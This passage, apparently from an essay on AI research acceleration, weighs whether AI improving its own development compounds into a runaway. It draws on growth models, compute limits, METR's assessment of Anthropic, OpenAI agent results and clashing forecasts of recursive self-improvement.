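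These results follow from assumed values and are not forecasts. The 24 years come from expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, much later than many forecasters now expect. Still, the example shows that feedback too weak to sustain itself can save decades.

Improvements can also compound across a group of laboratories even when they don't compound within any one of them. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each laboratory has an *R* of 0.7 by itself, but the pair has an *R* of 1.1. Similarly, improvements seem to compound across the economy even when they don't compound within individual firms.

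### Scarce computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so doubling labour alone speeds up software progress by about 41%. In Ord's formula, this is like cutting λ from 1 to 0.5, which lowers *p* from 1.2 to 0.7 if β is 0.8. A fixed supply of computers could therefore prevent a runaway even in a laboratory with no organizational problems.

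Better algorithms might offset this loss. As Forethought points out, they have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If every gain in efficiency let a laboratory run proportionally more experiments on the same machines, the lost half of λ would come back. But some algorithms may show their value only in very large models, and researchers wouldn't find those through small experiments.

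In practice, the supply of computers grows. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth in investment, computing power per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and get about tenfold yearly growth in what they call effective compute. This growth can keep progress fast even if *p* is below 1, as growing research budgets did for chipmakers. But it relies on investment growing about 2.5-fold every year. If investment stopped growing, the same figures would give about 4.5-fold growth a year.

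### Signs of acceleration

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Their main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

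The estimate depends on METR's method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

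Doubling the pace may have taken far more than twice the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

1. Capability depends on both software and the computing power used in training. If only software progress sped up, it had to speed up by more than the total did, perhaps by a factor of two to three.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If only labour rose, it had to rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
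3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up from internal models. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old.

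If Cotra's figure is roughly right, ten times the labour produces twice the progress, which gives a measure of the friction. This also counts against the most pessimistic view of computing power, in which the slowest-growing input limits overall progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that labour accelerated while computing power didn't, and progress still doubled. He thinks computing power could become the bottleneck later, which he always considered the more plausible version of the argument. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

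OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March the company's agents completed, without human help, 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to run and serve models. The heaviest users' bills were as high as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

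METR also measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the test. In METR's original results the horizon doubled every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the growth rate isn't rising, however steep the curve looks.

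### Work that software can't check

Most of these gains are in work that software can mark as right or wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures, but these lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by reinforcement learning on millions of automatically checked answers. A choice of research direction can't be checked this way, and if it can be checked at all, the check takes years.

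In one of its newer tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work. METR employees judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth equations describe efficiency, but Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make current kinds of model good at work that nobody can score by a clear rule. Efficiency could then keep accelerating while some parts of research still moved only as fast as the people doing them.

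### What would show compounding?

Nearly all these figures show acceleration or more capable agents. As Sunehag notes, progress can accelerate even if each comparable improvement takes more work, as long as enough extra work goes in.

In the opening equation, with *p* at 1.2 and no friction, the monthly percentage growth of *A* doubles in the first 25 months, again in the next 12.5 and again in the 6.25 after that. For any *p* above 1, each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before. METR has found roughly one such doubling at Anthropic, but a single increase in *k*, for example from the arrival of good coding agents, would look the same. A second doubling in less time than the first would be much better evidence of compounding.

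But a single doubling of the pace is still some evidence if it lasts. If ideas get harder to find, the effect of a one-off increase in labour should fade, and Cotra argues that AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold the faster pace. The longer the pace holds without extra computing power, the stronger the case that the loop is offsetting at least some of the added difficulty.

The choice of scale complicates any such test. Chess programs, for example, improve roughly linearly when measured by Elo rating but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The time horizon has a similar problem. Ord notes that it could become infinite if a model completed this kind of task with perfect reliability, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

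Tests of research ability are limited in a different way because their tasks usually stay the same, while a laboratory's problems get harder each year. In Burtsev's terms, the tests can help measure the gain but not the hardness. For example, efficiency on old tasks could double every three months even if the next real improvement took four times as much work to find as the last.

A better experiment would be a much larger version of the MetaRSI trial. A laboratory could give two successive models the same computing budget and ask each to improve the best current system. If the newer model repeatedly got a bigger gain from a harder starting point, the improvements would be compounding. Burtsev recommends that laboratories also track how much of each gain reaches the next model and how long each cycle takes. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times.

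Ord shows that no finite stretch of growth, however well measured, can prove that a runaway will or won't happen, because that depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has reached. Measurements can still show whether *p* is rising or falling.

### Forecasts that disagree about friction

Forecasters disagree about how much friction lies ahead. Cotra says that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the results several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and thinks a similar extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks.

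Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues summarize this view, even human-level AI might change society no more than the internet or smartphones did, and slowly enough for people to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. A hospital, for example, still has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators no matter how good its AI is. Their position is close to Hannan and Freeman's view of firms.

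Both views may be right about different things. A hospital's slowness to adopt AI delays the effects on patients, but it slows a laboratory's work on its next model only by reducing the laboratory's income. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside a laboratory despite structural inertia among its customers.

They conflict more directly over work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. If AI research needs a lot of open-ended judgment, and models don't acquire it, people will remain part of every cycle. By Amdahl's law, if a fifth of the work must be done at human speed, the whole process can run at most five times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. If models acquire that judgment, this limit disappears, and computing power and training time become the main constraints.

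Davidson takes a position in between. The results at Anthropic made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computers. He thinks that question could go either way. Even without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think the world could handle that.
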